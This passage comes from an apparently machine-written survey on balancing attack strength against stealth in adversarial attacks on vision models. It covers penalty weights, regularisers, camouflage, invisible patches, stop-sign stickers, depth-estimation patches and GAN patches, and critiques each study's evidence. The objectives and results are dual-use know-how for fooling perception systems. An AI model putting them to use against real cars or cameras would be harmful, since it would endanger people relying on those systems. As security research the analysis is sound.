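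Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth example of the same failure. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. A penalty turns the task into minimising cos x + λ sin x. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any λ above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit but cos x is at its maximum. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, leads to π/2. With that multiplier, a small step away from π/6 barely changes the total, but going all the way to π/2 lowers it. To check beforehand for such a dent in the front, a researcher would need to know the front around the limit, which already means solving the constrained problem.

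They also argue that penalties reduce accountability, because lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, whereas loosening a stated limit visibly changes the problem. The same applies to attack research. Someone who lowers λ until the success rate looks impressive has relaxed the stealth requirement, and a reader who sees only the final λ can't tell by how much.

### Alternatives to a hand-set weight

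One alternative is to optimise in stages, as Chen and colleagues did with the colours and opacity of their television patch. They expected the gradients for colour and opacity to conflict, especially early on, when a strong texture might be paired with a poor opacity setting and stand out. Their objective had no stealth loss, so they had no stealth weight to choose. Its four weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1) balance parts of the detector's own loss. The second stage would therefore make the patch more opaque if that fooled the detector better.

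*CapGen* (2024), a patch generator, separates attack strength and stealth more thoroughly. It first extracts the most common colours in the background, then optimises only which of those colours each pixel takes. The attack loss can't introduce a colour from outside this palette, even if doing so would strengthen the attack. The trade-off remains, but the choice of palette fixes part of it before optimisation starts.

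A researcher can also let λ adjust itself. In the Lagrangian method that Ramirez and colleagues describe, the computer updates the weight after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (L_stealth − τ))

η is a step size. The weight rises as long as the pattern is too conspicuous and falls when there is room to spare, so the researcher sets τ and the computer finds λ. With enough damping to stop the weight from oscillating, this method solved the cosine problem that defeats every fixed weight. In another of their tests, the goal was to make a classifier's average predicted probability for one class reach 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried landed on the target, while the self-adjusting weight did so for step sizes spanning several orders of magnitude.

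Gradient balancing also recomputes the weights at every step, but without a target level. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, used it to make one person's photograph pass as another's in face recognition, by editing features such as a smile or a moustache. They chose the weights to minimise

‖ ω₁ g_stealth + ω₂ g_attack ‖², with ω₁ + ω₂ = 1

where each g is the gradient of one loss, and each weight has to stay above a preset floor. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the attack gradient is three times as long, weights of 0.75 for stealth and 0.25 for attack make them cancel. At such a point, called Pareto-stationary, no small step can improve both losses.

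The gradients can cancel at many different compromises between attack strength and stealth, so cancellation alone does not determine which one the attacker gets. In the invented example, increasing the boldness s always increases success and reduces stealth, so the two gradients oppose each other at every s above zero. Every patch is already Pareto-stationary, and without the floors, gradient balancing would stop wherever it started. The floors push the result towards one aim or the other, and a person still has to set them.

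The measured benefit of balancing in *Adv-Attribute* is small. Across six tests, each with 1,000 pairs of faces, balancing raised the attack success rate by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points over a fixed weight. Jia and colleagues say that a fixed weight can damage image quality, which would be a better reason to use balancing. But they report image-quality scores only for the balanced version, so readers can't tell whether balancing raised the success rate at the same level of stealth.

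Evolutionary search can look for the whole Pareto front at once. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines and randomly alters them, and retains the better ones. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020) treats lowering the probability of a correct label and keeping the perturbation small as separate objectives. The search produces a set of non-dominated attacks, from which a person can choose after seeing how each trades off the two objectives. The method needs only the model's outputs, and the objectives don't have to be differentiable.

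Their algorithm still uses weights, but it spreads many sets of them across the range and solves for all of them together. It replaces the sum with a Tchebycheff score, which is the larger of the two weighted shortfalls from an ideal result. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), who combine several attack losses in *MOS-Attack*, note that this kind of score can target any part of the front, including the dents. In the three-patch example, the ideal would be a visibility of 0 and a success rate of 1. With a weight of 0.4 on visibility and 0.6 on missing success, the scores are 0.6 for no patch, 0.42 for the pale patch and 0.8 for the bold one. Lower scores are better, so the pale patch now ranks first.

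Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not produce better attacks than earlier methods. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) points out one obstacle, which is that an evolutionary attack that works on tiny images can deteriorate as the number of values to optimise grows. The front's relevance also depends on what its axes measure. Baia and colleagues searched for sequences of Instagram-style photo filters with high attack success and low detection, but the detector was software, so their front is little evidence of what human observers would notice. A person or a rule must also choose a point on the front. *OASIS* (2026), which covers attacks on text, uses one algorithm to find the front of success against perturbation and a separate formula to select a single compromise from it.

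Evolutionary search doesn't require a whole front, either. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, evolved a single noise pattern to fool a classifier on many different images, using one objective:

maximise Γ(δ) − λ · max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)

Γ is the misclassification rate and ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the pattern. The penalty applies only to the excess over ε, which avoids the problem with weighted sums. In the three-patch example, penalising only visibility above 1 gives the pale patch a score of 0.3 and the bold patch 1 − λ, so any λ above 0.7 selects the pale one.

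Wang and colleagues tightened ε from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. The pattern's size fell from about 110 to about 40, still slightly over the final limit, as a soft penalty allows. The pattern lowered the GoogLeNet classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. An earlier evolutionary attack by Gupta and colleagues (2024) had lowered it to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared pixel change of about 394, compared with under 50 for Wang and colleagues' attack. Gupta's team had tried both a fixed limit and a two-objective search for the front. Their comparison could have helped show which approach works better, but Wang and colleagues describe its result inconsistently, naming the fixed limit as the winner in one passage and the two-objective search in another.

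## Regularisation that limits size, roughness and colour

A stealth loss can be any formula meant to rise as a pattern becomes more conspicuous. The simplest ones, called regularisers, depend only on the pattern's pixels: how much their values have changed, how many have changed, how sharply neighbours differ, and whether a printer could produce the colours. They take little computation, and most work directly with gradients. However, researchers adopted the roughness and colour penalties largely so that patterns would survive printing and photography, and a pattern can score perfectly on both and still be conspicuous from across a room.

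### Size

A norm turns the pixel changes δ₁, …, δₙ into a single number. Three are common:

L∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ δᵢ² )

L1 = Σ |δᵢ|

The choice of norm affects where the strongest attack puts its changes. Suppose an image has four pixels and the model's output is their weighted sum, with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1. Each limit below is just loose enough to let every pixel change by 1.

| Limit | Strongest change it allows | Shift in the output |
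|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| L2 ≤ 2 | 1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 6.9 |
| L1 ≤ 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 12 |

In a linear model, an L∞ limit produces a faint speckle across the whole image. An L2 limit lets the sensitive pixels change more than the rest. An L1 limit puts the whole change on the most sensitive pixel, leaving one glaring spot and the rest of the image untouched. Halving any of these limits halves the shift in the model's output.

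A tight limit on pixel changes can make an attack fail in front of a camera. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition by altering digital photographs. When they could change any pixel of the face, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as much, so they judged such faint changes unlikely to work physically. Xu and colleagues later produced faint patterns that still worked after being printed and photographed, but with the viewpoint nearly fixed.

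### Area

An adversarial patch has a limit on area instead. A mask M, equal to one inside the permitted region and zero outside, enforces it:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · δ

Sharif and colleagues limited their attack to the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. One of the models still recognised one of the three wearers in all of his photographs with these frames. He was the only person from the laboratory who wore glasses in that model's training photographs, so the model may have learned to associate glasses with him. Frames covering 10% of the image prevented recognition in 80% of his photographs, but Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that these were more conspicuous.

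An area limit does not restrict what fills the region, so a small square of clashing colours satisfies it as well as a small square that matches the wall.

### Roughness and printable colour

The glasses also introduced two penalties that many later physical attacks have used. The first is total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² )

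Suppose half the pixels in an 8 by 8 grid are black (0) and half are white (1). The total variation is 8 if the left half is black and the right half white, but about 83 if the pixels form a chequerboard. Both grids are equally far from plain grey under every norm above, so total variation distinguishes patterns that those distances do not.

The second is the non-printability score (NPS). For a pixel of colour c, it multiplies together the distances between c and each colour p in a set P of printable colours:

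NPS(c) = Π_{p∈P} |c − p|

The score is zero if c is in P, and the pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. Sharif and colleagues reduced P to 30 representative colours, which makes the penalty very uneven. A colour at a distance of 1 from all 30 would score 1, but at a distance of 0.5 it would score about a billionth. The penalty therefore acts mainly on extreme colours, and its weight is even harder to interpret than most.

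The full objective was:

minimise Σ_{x∈X} L_attack(x + r) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

X is a set of photographs of the wearer. Sharif and colleagues set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25 because these values worked and each run took too long for a broad search. They penalise roughness because natural images change colour gradually, so a smooth pattern should look less suspicious, and because cameras are unlikely to record extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately. They include the colour penalty only to help with printing.

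Neither penalty depends on what people expect to see. A plain orange square has a total variation of zero, and if the printer can produce that orange, its non-printability score is zero too. Any stealth in this attack comes mostly from using glasses, which people often wear.

In the physical attack, people wearing the glasses avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of their photographs. Their success rate at impersonating a specific person ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. Sharif and colleagues wrote that only studies with human participants could adequately measure how inconspicuous the glasses were, and left such studies to future work.

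### Stickers that pass as graffiti

Road signs are a harder case, because a camera on a car sees them from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, called their attack Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Its objective combines a norm, a mask and the colour penalty:

minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E_{x} [ J( f(x + T(M · δ)), y_target ) ]

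The last term is an average like the one in EOT, but it covers real photographs of the sign as well as simulated views, and T moves the pattern as the sign moves. Eykholt and colleagues first used an L1 penalty, which concentrated the changes on the parts of the sign where the classifier was most vulnerable, much as in the four-pixel example. They used the result to choose the masked region, then computed the final pattern with an L2 penalty.

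They could shape the mask to look like graffiti, which they expected people to see and ignore. The objective has no term for resemblance to graffiti, so λ does not affect that resemblance.

Black and white stickers on a stop sign made the classifier give the attackers' chosen label in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The figures for a second classifier were 80% and 87.5%. Each trial was one image, and the classifier wasn't controlling the car. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), a multi-sticker variant of this attack, RP2, still outperformed every other attack in the comparison. These results don't test the graffiti argument, which depends on how common vandalised signs are on a given street and how people there react to them.

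### What happens without the penalties

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) compares patches that hide people from a detector, some computed with the roughness penalty and some without. The two groups were about equally strong in digital tests. These tests didn't involve a camera, so they couldn't measure the benefit the penalty is supposed to bring.

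Removing the colour penalty seemed to weaken the attack. An established patch design lowered the detector's average precision from 100% to 24.97%, while a version computed without the penalty lowered it only to 44.60%. This compares just two patches, so the gap may have come from the training run. Still, neither result suggests that an attacker must give up strength to satisfy these two penalties, as a penalty that enforced stealth would usually require.

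Bagley and colleagues added a new regulariser that groups the patch's pixels into a few thousand flat-coloured cells, which keep their structure at greater distances from the camera than fine detail does. Their best patch lowered average precision to 16.28%. In physical tests, the new patches were shown on a screen in front of cardboard figures 2 to 9 metres away, and they outperformed the established design at most distances. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 cells were too coarse to work well even in digital tests.

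This regularisation makes the attack stronger but does not make the patch harder for a person to notice. To improve stealth, Bagley and colleagues suggest changing what carries the patch, for instance by putting it on a T-shirt.

### An invisible patch on a screen

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, went back to hiding the pattern, this time with a model of what people can see. Their invisible adversarial patch begins as an exact copy of the pixels it covers. The attack is white-box, and its first step is to choose a location in the image by scoring every possible window:

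G = Σ_{window} J_y / Sens, where Sens = 1 / (σ + a small constant)

J_y is high where the model uses the image as evidence for the correct label. Sens estimates how easily a person would notice a change, and σ measures how much the image varies around a pixel. The score is therefore high in textured areas that influence the model's prediction. The method measures variation horizontally and vertically and uses the smaller value. Along a clean vertical edge, colours vary from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the method treats the edge as sensitive and the patch tends to avoid it.

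The second step changes the pixels to minimise:

w₁ · L(target label) − w₂ · L(correct label) + w₃ · D

D is the average change per pixel, weighted by Sens, so a change to smooth sky adds more to D than the same change to gravel. Dutta and Zhang also restrict how each pixel may change. They average the gradient over the red, green and blue channels, then scale all three values by the same factor, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its base colour. They set no norm bound. The process stops once the model is 90% confident in the wrong label, or after 1,000 steps.

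IAP was tested on 1,000 photographs, with a patch covering 14% of each. Each trial used one photograph that the model had classified correctly, and the attack succeeded if the model then labelled it "toaster". The table compares IAP with a patch of the same size under a norm bound of 16 out of 255, and with LaVAN, an earlier patch with unrestricted colours. SSIM is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, calculated here only inside the patch.

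| Model | IAP: ASR | IAP: SSIM | Bounded patch: ASR | Bounded patch: SSIM | LaVAN: ASR | LaVAN: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 0.94 | 97.8% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.010 |
| VGG16 | 99.1% | 0.90 | 96.5% | 0.81 | 93.6% | 0.002 |
| Swin Tiny | 99.6% | 0.98 | 98.8% | 0.80 | 99.7% | 0.005 |
| Swin Base | 99.4% | 0.97 | 70.5% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.004 |

IAP did better than the bounded patch on both measures for every model. Its success rate was at most 0.6 percentage points lower than LaVAN's, and its images were much closer to the originals. On face recognition, its average success rate was slightly lower, between 94.5% and 99.4%.

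Most of the stealth comes from the colour-preserving rule, a fixed restriction on how pixels may change, and very little comes from the stealth loss. When Dutta and Zhang raised w₃, the weight on the stealth loss, from 0 to 13, the success rate stayed between 98.8% and 99.1% and the SSIM between 0.943 and 0.946. When they replaced the rule with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts each colour channel separately, success rose from 99.4% to 100% and the SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Someone who varied only w₃ would see almost no trade-off and might wrongly conclude that stealth does not reduce attack success.

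Area also had an unexpected effect:

| Share of the image covered | ASR | SSIM inside the patch | SSIM of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.992 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.991 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 0.991 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.994 |

A larger region made the glasses attack stronger but easier to see, whereas a larger patch made IAP both stronger and fainter, because the attack could spread the change over more pixels. An area limit would therefore have made IAP weaker and easier to see. The whole-image scores barely reflect this difference, since most of the image is unchanged in every case.

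Dutta and Zhang then asked 28 people to look for the patches. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, with one clean image and one containing either an IAP patch or a bounded one. They could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither was adversarial. On average they picked out the IAP image in 4.2% of pairs and the image with the bounded patch in 94.5%.

The 4.2% figure is more impressive because the participants were well placed to notice the alteration. All had a background in machine learning, 82% knew about adversarial examples, and they saw the original image beside the altered one, which a passer-by would not. But 4.2% doesn't mean that people did worse than guessing, because "both clean" was an allowed answer. Participants with a faint suspicion could still choose it, and a test that forced a choice between left and right might have revealed some of those suspicions.

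The larger limitation is that these images were digital, so every pixel value reached the viewer and the model intact. Dutta and Zhang also printed some patches, which caused a wrong label in 70% of cases on average, with five types of object and five images of each. They started these patches from a picture of a sticker instead of the pixels the patches would cover, counted any wrong label as a success, and report no test of how visible the printed patches were. The 4.2% and the 70% therefore come from different patches, and these results don't show that a printed patch can both fool a model and escape notice.

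The digital result still matters to defenders because many defences search for a conspicuous region and remove it. Against one such defence, SAC, IAP had a 100% success rate, while the next best attack reached 11.6%. IAP's success rate was at least 78.6% against each of six defences.

### Features that survive the camera

Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, claim to ease the trade-off for physical attacks too. They build on robust features, image features that stay predictive under small changes. When they added noise to a photograph of a black swan, the model's attention moved from the texture of the feathers to the neck, head and beak. The attention stayed in roughly the same place after they printed and photographed the image, so they reasoned that an attack made from robust features should also survive printing and photographing.

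They first compute features of the target label that three models still recognise under added noise. They then weaken the features that support the correct label and blend the new ones in. A mask m controls how much of the blend shows at each point, and an extra loss restrains it:

L_stealth = w₃ · ‖m‖₁ + w₄ · TV(m) − w₅ · SSIM(x′, x)

The L1 term shrinks the altered regions, the total variation term smooths their outlines, and the last term rewards similarity to the original. Here the old penalties do make the changes harder to notice, because they act on where the image changes and not on the colours of a patch. A transparency setting, like the adjustable opacity of Chen and colleagues' television patch, then fades the changes further.

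The comparison covers two patch attacks (Copy/Paste and TPA), one attack that uses reflected light (RFLA) and one attack that alters the whole image (CleanSheet). An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. The success rates are averages over the three models used to compute the attacks, except in the fourth column, where they are averages over nine other models.

| Attack | Digital ASR | Printed ASR | Printed ASR, other models | SSIM, digital images |
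|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy/Paste | 78% | 39% | 14% | 0.56 |
| TPA | 92% | 45% | 10% | 0.68 |
| RFLA | 87% | 45% | 16% | 0.84 |
| CleanSheet | 94% | 46% | 19% | 0.77 |
| Robust features | 99% | 83% | 44% | 0.89 |

Printing and photographing roughly halved the success of the four older attacks but reduced that of the robust-feature attack by only about a sixth. This fits the earlier evidence that coarse patterns survive cameras better than fine ones. On digital images, the robust-feature attack had the highest success and the highest similarity of the five.

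The physical claim is only half supported, because Wang and colleagues measured success on photographs of the printed images but calculated similarity on the digital files. They show some of the photographs, but report no similarity scores for them and no test with human observers. They also caution that people can perceive robust features, so adding them directly would make an attack easier to spot. The features that keep the attack working through a camera may therefore also make it visible to a bystander, and the mask and transparency setting can only reduce that visibility.

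The claim that the new attack is the most robust also rests partly on its higher starting success rate. As the viewing angle increased from 15° to 45°, its success on the three models fell from 79% to 56%, a relative loss of 29%. TPA's success fell from 41% to 32%, a relative loss of 22%. The new attack did hold up best over distance, with success falling from 83% at 10 centimetres to 74% at 20 centimetres, but a robot crossing a room would usually first see a printed picture from metres away.

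## Camouflage that makes a visible pattern look ordinary

An attacker who can't make a pattern faint can disguise it instead. In visual camouflage, the stealth loss measures the pattern's distance from a chosen reference, such as a photograph of rust, rather than from the unaltered object, so it permits large changes to pixel values. The loss does not test whether the reference suits the place, so a pattern could match the photograph of rust perfectly and still look wrong on a plastic sign.

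### Borrowing a texture

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, based their attack, AdvCam, on style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the colours and textures of another. The attacker chooses an object, a region to alter and a reference image for the style. AdvCam then minimises

L_style + L_content + L_smooth + β · L_attack

The style term compares the altered image x′ with the reference x_s, using the features that an image-recognition network F computes from each:

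L_style = Σ_l ‖ Gram(F_l(x_s)) − Gram(F_l(x′)) ‖²

F_l, the output of layer l, consists of many feature maps, each showing how strongly one feature, such as a colour or an edge direction, appears at each point. The Gram matrix has an entry for every pair of features. Multiplying the two maps point by point and adding up the products gives the entry, which is large if the two features tend to appear in the same places but doesn't depend on where those places are.

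In an invented example with two features and four points, the entries come out as follows:

| Picture | Brown | Streak | Brown × brown | Streak × streak | Brown × streak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown streaks on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brown streaks spread out | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brown area beside grey streaks | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

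With the first picture as the reference, the second has a style loss of zero even though the streaks have moved. The third has a loss of 8, because the brown-streak entry appears twice in the matrix and is off by 2 each time. The attack loss can therefore determine where the stains go with little increase in style loss, as long as they still look like stains.

The content term compares the deeper features of the altered and original images position by position, so that a street sign still looks like a street sign. Duan and colleagues treat this term as optional when the altered region contains nothing recognisable. The smoothness term is the total variation penalty from the glasses attack. When the attacker chooses the wrong label, the attack loss is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the chosen one.

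AdvCam also prepares the attack for varied viewing conditions by using the worst-case attack loss over simulated rotations, sizes and colour shifts, whereas EOT uses the average.

Duan and colleagues used attack weights β from 1,000 to 10,000. These large values mean little on their own because the losses have different units.

The camouflage can also go on the object's surroundings. In one of their digital examples, altered posters on a wall made a classifier label a minivan parked in front of the wall as a traffic light.

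### Which images the 130 participants judged

To test AdvCam's stealth, Duan and colleagues made three altered versions of each of 150 photographs, one with an ordinary adversarial patch, one with a faint digital perturbation with a norm bound of 16 out of 255, and one with AdvCam. They showed the altered images one at a time to 130 people recruited online, asked whether each was "natural and realistic", and collected 1,953 judgements.

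| Attack | Successful images, out of 150 | Called natural |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 101 | 19.0% |
| Faint perturbation | 132 | 77.3% |
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% |

A large, visible change therefore looked about as natural as a faint one. AdvCam and the faint perturbation differ by 3.4 percentage points, which is too little to rank them. Duan and colleagues give a margin of about 1.5 points on each figure, roughly one standard error if each attack received a third of the judgements.

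Participants saw only successful attacks. For each AdvCam image, Duan and colleagues raised β until the classifier gave the chosen wrong label, and they discarded the 28 images for which no β up to 10,000 worked. This is useful for comparing appearance because all the attacks shown work. But the discarded images would have needed a higher β, which would probably have made them look less natural. The 80.7% therefore applies only to photographs on which AdvCam succeeded.

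The ranking changes when failed attacks are counted. Multiplying each method's success rate by how often its results were judged natural gives about 66% for AdvCam, 68% for the faint perturbation and 13% for the ordinary patch. By this rough calculation, AdvCam is at best level with the faint perturbation.

Two other design choices make it hard to apply the scores to a street or a home. The style reference was another photograph from the same category, so AdvCam might give one backpack the texture of another, which is an easy disguise. Participants also didn't rate any unaltered photographs, so there is no baseline for the 80.7% score. That score would be close to perfect if people called only 85% of ordinary photographs natural, but it would mean AdvCam leaves visible traces if they called 99% natural.

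The best argument for AdvCam comes from its physical tests, in which attacks had to fool the classifier from photographs of a printed pattern. The norm-bounded attack, no longer faint, needed changes of up to 128 out of 255 in one scenario and failed even at that bound in another. AdvCam worked in both. However, Duan and colleagues show successful photographs from these tests but give no success rate, and the naturalness ratings cover only the digital images.

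### Disguised patches that distort distance

A robot or car with a single camera can use monocular depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to every point in one image. An attacker who fools this network can make an obstacle seem nearer or farther away without changing how the machine classifies it.

In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022) attacked a self-driving car's depth estimates of other vehicles. They used style transfer to make the patch look natural. They also drew on the older idea of limiting area, trying to keep the patch small by searching for the part of the object where it would do the most damage. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes this step as optimising a rectangular region along with the pattern.

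Cheng and colleagues used a patch covering a ninth of a vehicle's rear to produce a mean depth error of more than 6 metres. The attack also had a 93% success rate against a system that uses the depth estimates to detect objects in three dimensions. In field tests with a real vehicle on three routes, the detection rate fell from 90.70% to 5.16% of continuous video frames. This is strong physical evidence for a camouflaged attack, but none of these figures measures crashes, emergency stops or how the patch looks to another driver.

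Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) object in *SAAM* that Cheng's team trained the patch for one object at a fixed distance from the camera, so it would not work at other distances. The field tests are some evidence against this, although a patch that works at only one distance could produce the same result if the car followed at that distance.

Guesmi and colleagues' own patch is for indoor scenes and uses a different disguise. It starts as a natural image N, such as a painting or poster, and adds bounded noise δ:

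patch = N + δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

minimise L_depth + 0.5 · TV(patch)

L_depth falls as the predicted depth within the patch moves away from its original value. The attack's stealth relies on people seeing a poster that looks natural and not noticing the noise added to it.

The size of that change is unclear, because Guesmi and colleagues give ε as 0.3 in their text and 0.03 in their table of settings. On a scale of 0 to 255, these would be about 77, an obvious change, and 8, a faint one. Their similarity scores fit the smaller value better. SSIM between the patch and the original picture was 0.91 to 0.93, while patches bounded at 16 out of 255 in Dutta and Zhang's tests scored about 0.8.

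Guesmi and colleagues tested four depth models. With a patch covering 1% of the image, the mean depth error ranged from 0.42 to 0.58, and the predicted depth changed by more than 0.1 at 97% to 99% of the affected points. They describe the error as a percentage, but their formula averages the absolute change without dividing by the true distance. Both measures count only points inside the patch, so the "99% ratio of the affected region" refers to nearly all of the patch rather than the whole scene.

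A random patch produced an error of only 0.01, so the damage here comes from the computed pattern and not from having an unfamiliar square in view. The control result was much less clear in the tests on robot policies, where random noise alone caused many failures.

That pattern is fragile, however. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) cut the error from 0.58 to 0.25, and blurring cut it to 0.18 or less. Kurakin and colleagues found the same weakness in faint perturbations, so a camera might well undo much of this attack.

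Guesmi and colleagues conclude from the SSIM scores that people could not tell the patch from the original picture, but they report no test with human observers. SSIM compares the patch only with that picture, so it doesn't measure how strange a poster looks on the front of a chair. This matters because they also hid objects by placing the patch on them.

### Repainting a vehicle by editing its image

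A newer method changes the look of the whole object. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on network, called a ControlNet, to steer a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The steered model repaints a vehicle in a photograph while keeping its shape. Once trained, the system produces a camouflaged image in about 7 or 8 seconds, compared with 22 for AdvCam, which optimises each image separately.

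Two kinds of disguise were tried. The first makes the vehicle look like its immediate surroundings. A moving car would need constant repainting to keep matching them, so the second imitates something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car in a car park or sky for an aeroplane.

Training happens in two stages. The first uses no attack loss:

L_structure + a · L_style + b · L_background

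L_structure penalises changes in lightness across the vehicle, which helps preserve its visible shape. L_style compares the vehicle's average features with those of the reference area. L_background, which applies only when the vehicle is made to match its surroundings, penalises errors in redrawing the rest of the scene. The second stage adds an attack loss, which falls when the detector treats the vehicle as background, and a colour loss, which keeps the vehicle close to its colours from the first stage.

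Fang and colleagues added the colour loss because, during the second stage, the model shifted the vehicle's colours in ways that helped to fool the detector but barely changed the style loss. A stealth loss constrains only the aspects of appearance that it measures, so optimisation tends to alter the others.

The order of the stages also matters because early in training, the model often fails to draw the vehicle. The detector then correctly reports no vehicle, which an attack loss applied this early would count as a success.

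The table shows the average precision of the Faster R-CNN detector on two sets of photographs, COCO (mostly taken from the ground) and LINZ (taken from the air). A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. Diff-PGD is an earlier camouflage method based on a diffusion model. The full method's figures come from the main results because its rows in the test without the attack loss appear to have the two datasets swapped.

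| Attack | COCO, surroundings | COCO, scene object | LINZ, surroundings | LINZ, scene object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 85.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| AdvCam | 64.7% | 66.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Diff-PGD | 61.1% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.4% |
| Repainting without attack loss | 67.2% | 65.1% | 92.4% | 77.2% |
| Full method | 15.0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 27.5% |

Repainting lowered detection accuracy even without an attack loss. On COCO, it reduced average precision about as much as AdvCam did with one. Against a second detector, ViTDet, repainting vehicles in aerial images to match an object in the scene cut average precision from 97.8% to 52.9%. A car the colour of a field is hard to find even without a computed pattern. Any study of camouflage therefore needs a control with the disguise but no attack, just as a study of patches needs one with random noise.

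Most of the remaining drop comes from the attack loss. The comparison with the two older methods is less certain because Fang and colleagues had to adapt both, which were designed for classifiers and accept only square reference patches.

Image cleaning also weakened the camouflage less than it weakened the noise on Guesmi and colleagues' poster. When the vehicle matched its surroundings, denoising raised average precision on COCO only from 15.0% to 29.8%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the camouflage changing the vehicle's overall appearance instead of relying on fine detail.

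For human evidence, they asked people which method's vehicle best matched the reference area.

| Disguise | Fang and colleagues | Diff-PGD | AdvCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 53.1% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Scene object | 85.3% | 11.7% | 3.0% |

The description of the study doesn't include the number of participants. The question also measures how well each method copied its reference, not whether people would find the vehicle suspicious. A car covered in convincing foliage might win this vote and still attract attention in a car park.

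A second study, by Fang and colleagues, came closer to the right question because participants chose which vehicle looked most natural in the scene. The study compared the full method with versions that lacked one of its losses or used a single training stage, rather than with rival methods, whose differences in shape or attack strength could also affect people's judgements. Participants preferred the full method in 71.4% of cases on LINZ and 94.6% on COCO. This is good evidence that the added components improve appearance, but participants could not choose an unaltered vehicle, so the vehicle they preferred could still look odd.

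The physical evidence is slight. Fang and colleagues projected camouflage onto small 3D-printed models for 15 test images, and the detector's confidence fell below the detection threshold every time. They acknowledge that their method doesn't model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes in viewpoint, all of which a robot would encounter when driving around a parked car.

### Searching only among plausible pictures

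The attacks so far compute a pattern and penalise it for straying from a reference. A generative model offers a different approach, which is to search only among pictures that the model can produce. The model, or generator G, turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. After training on real photographs, it tends to produce images that resemble them. The attacker then optimises z instead of the pixels:

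minimise L_attack( G(z) )

Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced this method for hiding objects from detectors in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. Their generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which it was trained against a second network that was trained to tell its images from real ones. As *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) explains, the search starts from a random z. Each step generates a patch, adds it to a training image, and runs the detector on the result. The gradient then passes back through the detector and the generator to show how z should change. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, suggests that object-like patterns of this kind also survive printing and photography better than random-looking ones.

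The objective has no stealth loss, so it has no λ. The attacker settles part of the trade-off beforehand by choosing the generator, as with CapGen's fixed palette. But the trade-off can still arise through z, because a generator produces convincing pictures for values of z like those it saw in training, and its output can deteriorate as z moves outside that range. Letting z move farther from the training range gives the attacker more patches to choose from, but less assurance that they look natural.

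A search restricted to plausible pictures can find a stronger patch than an unrestricted search. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches* gives the example of TnT, an attack by Doan and colleagues (2021) whose generator was trained on pictures of flowers. TnT's success rate was up to three times that of the unrestricted patch LaVAN. LaVAN's search could in principle have found the same flower patches, so the gap must come from how well each method searched or how the researchers set up the test.

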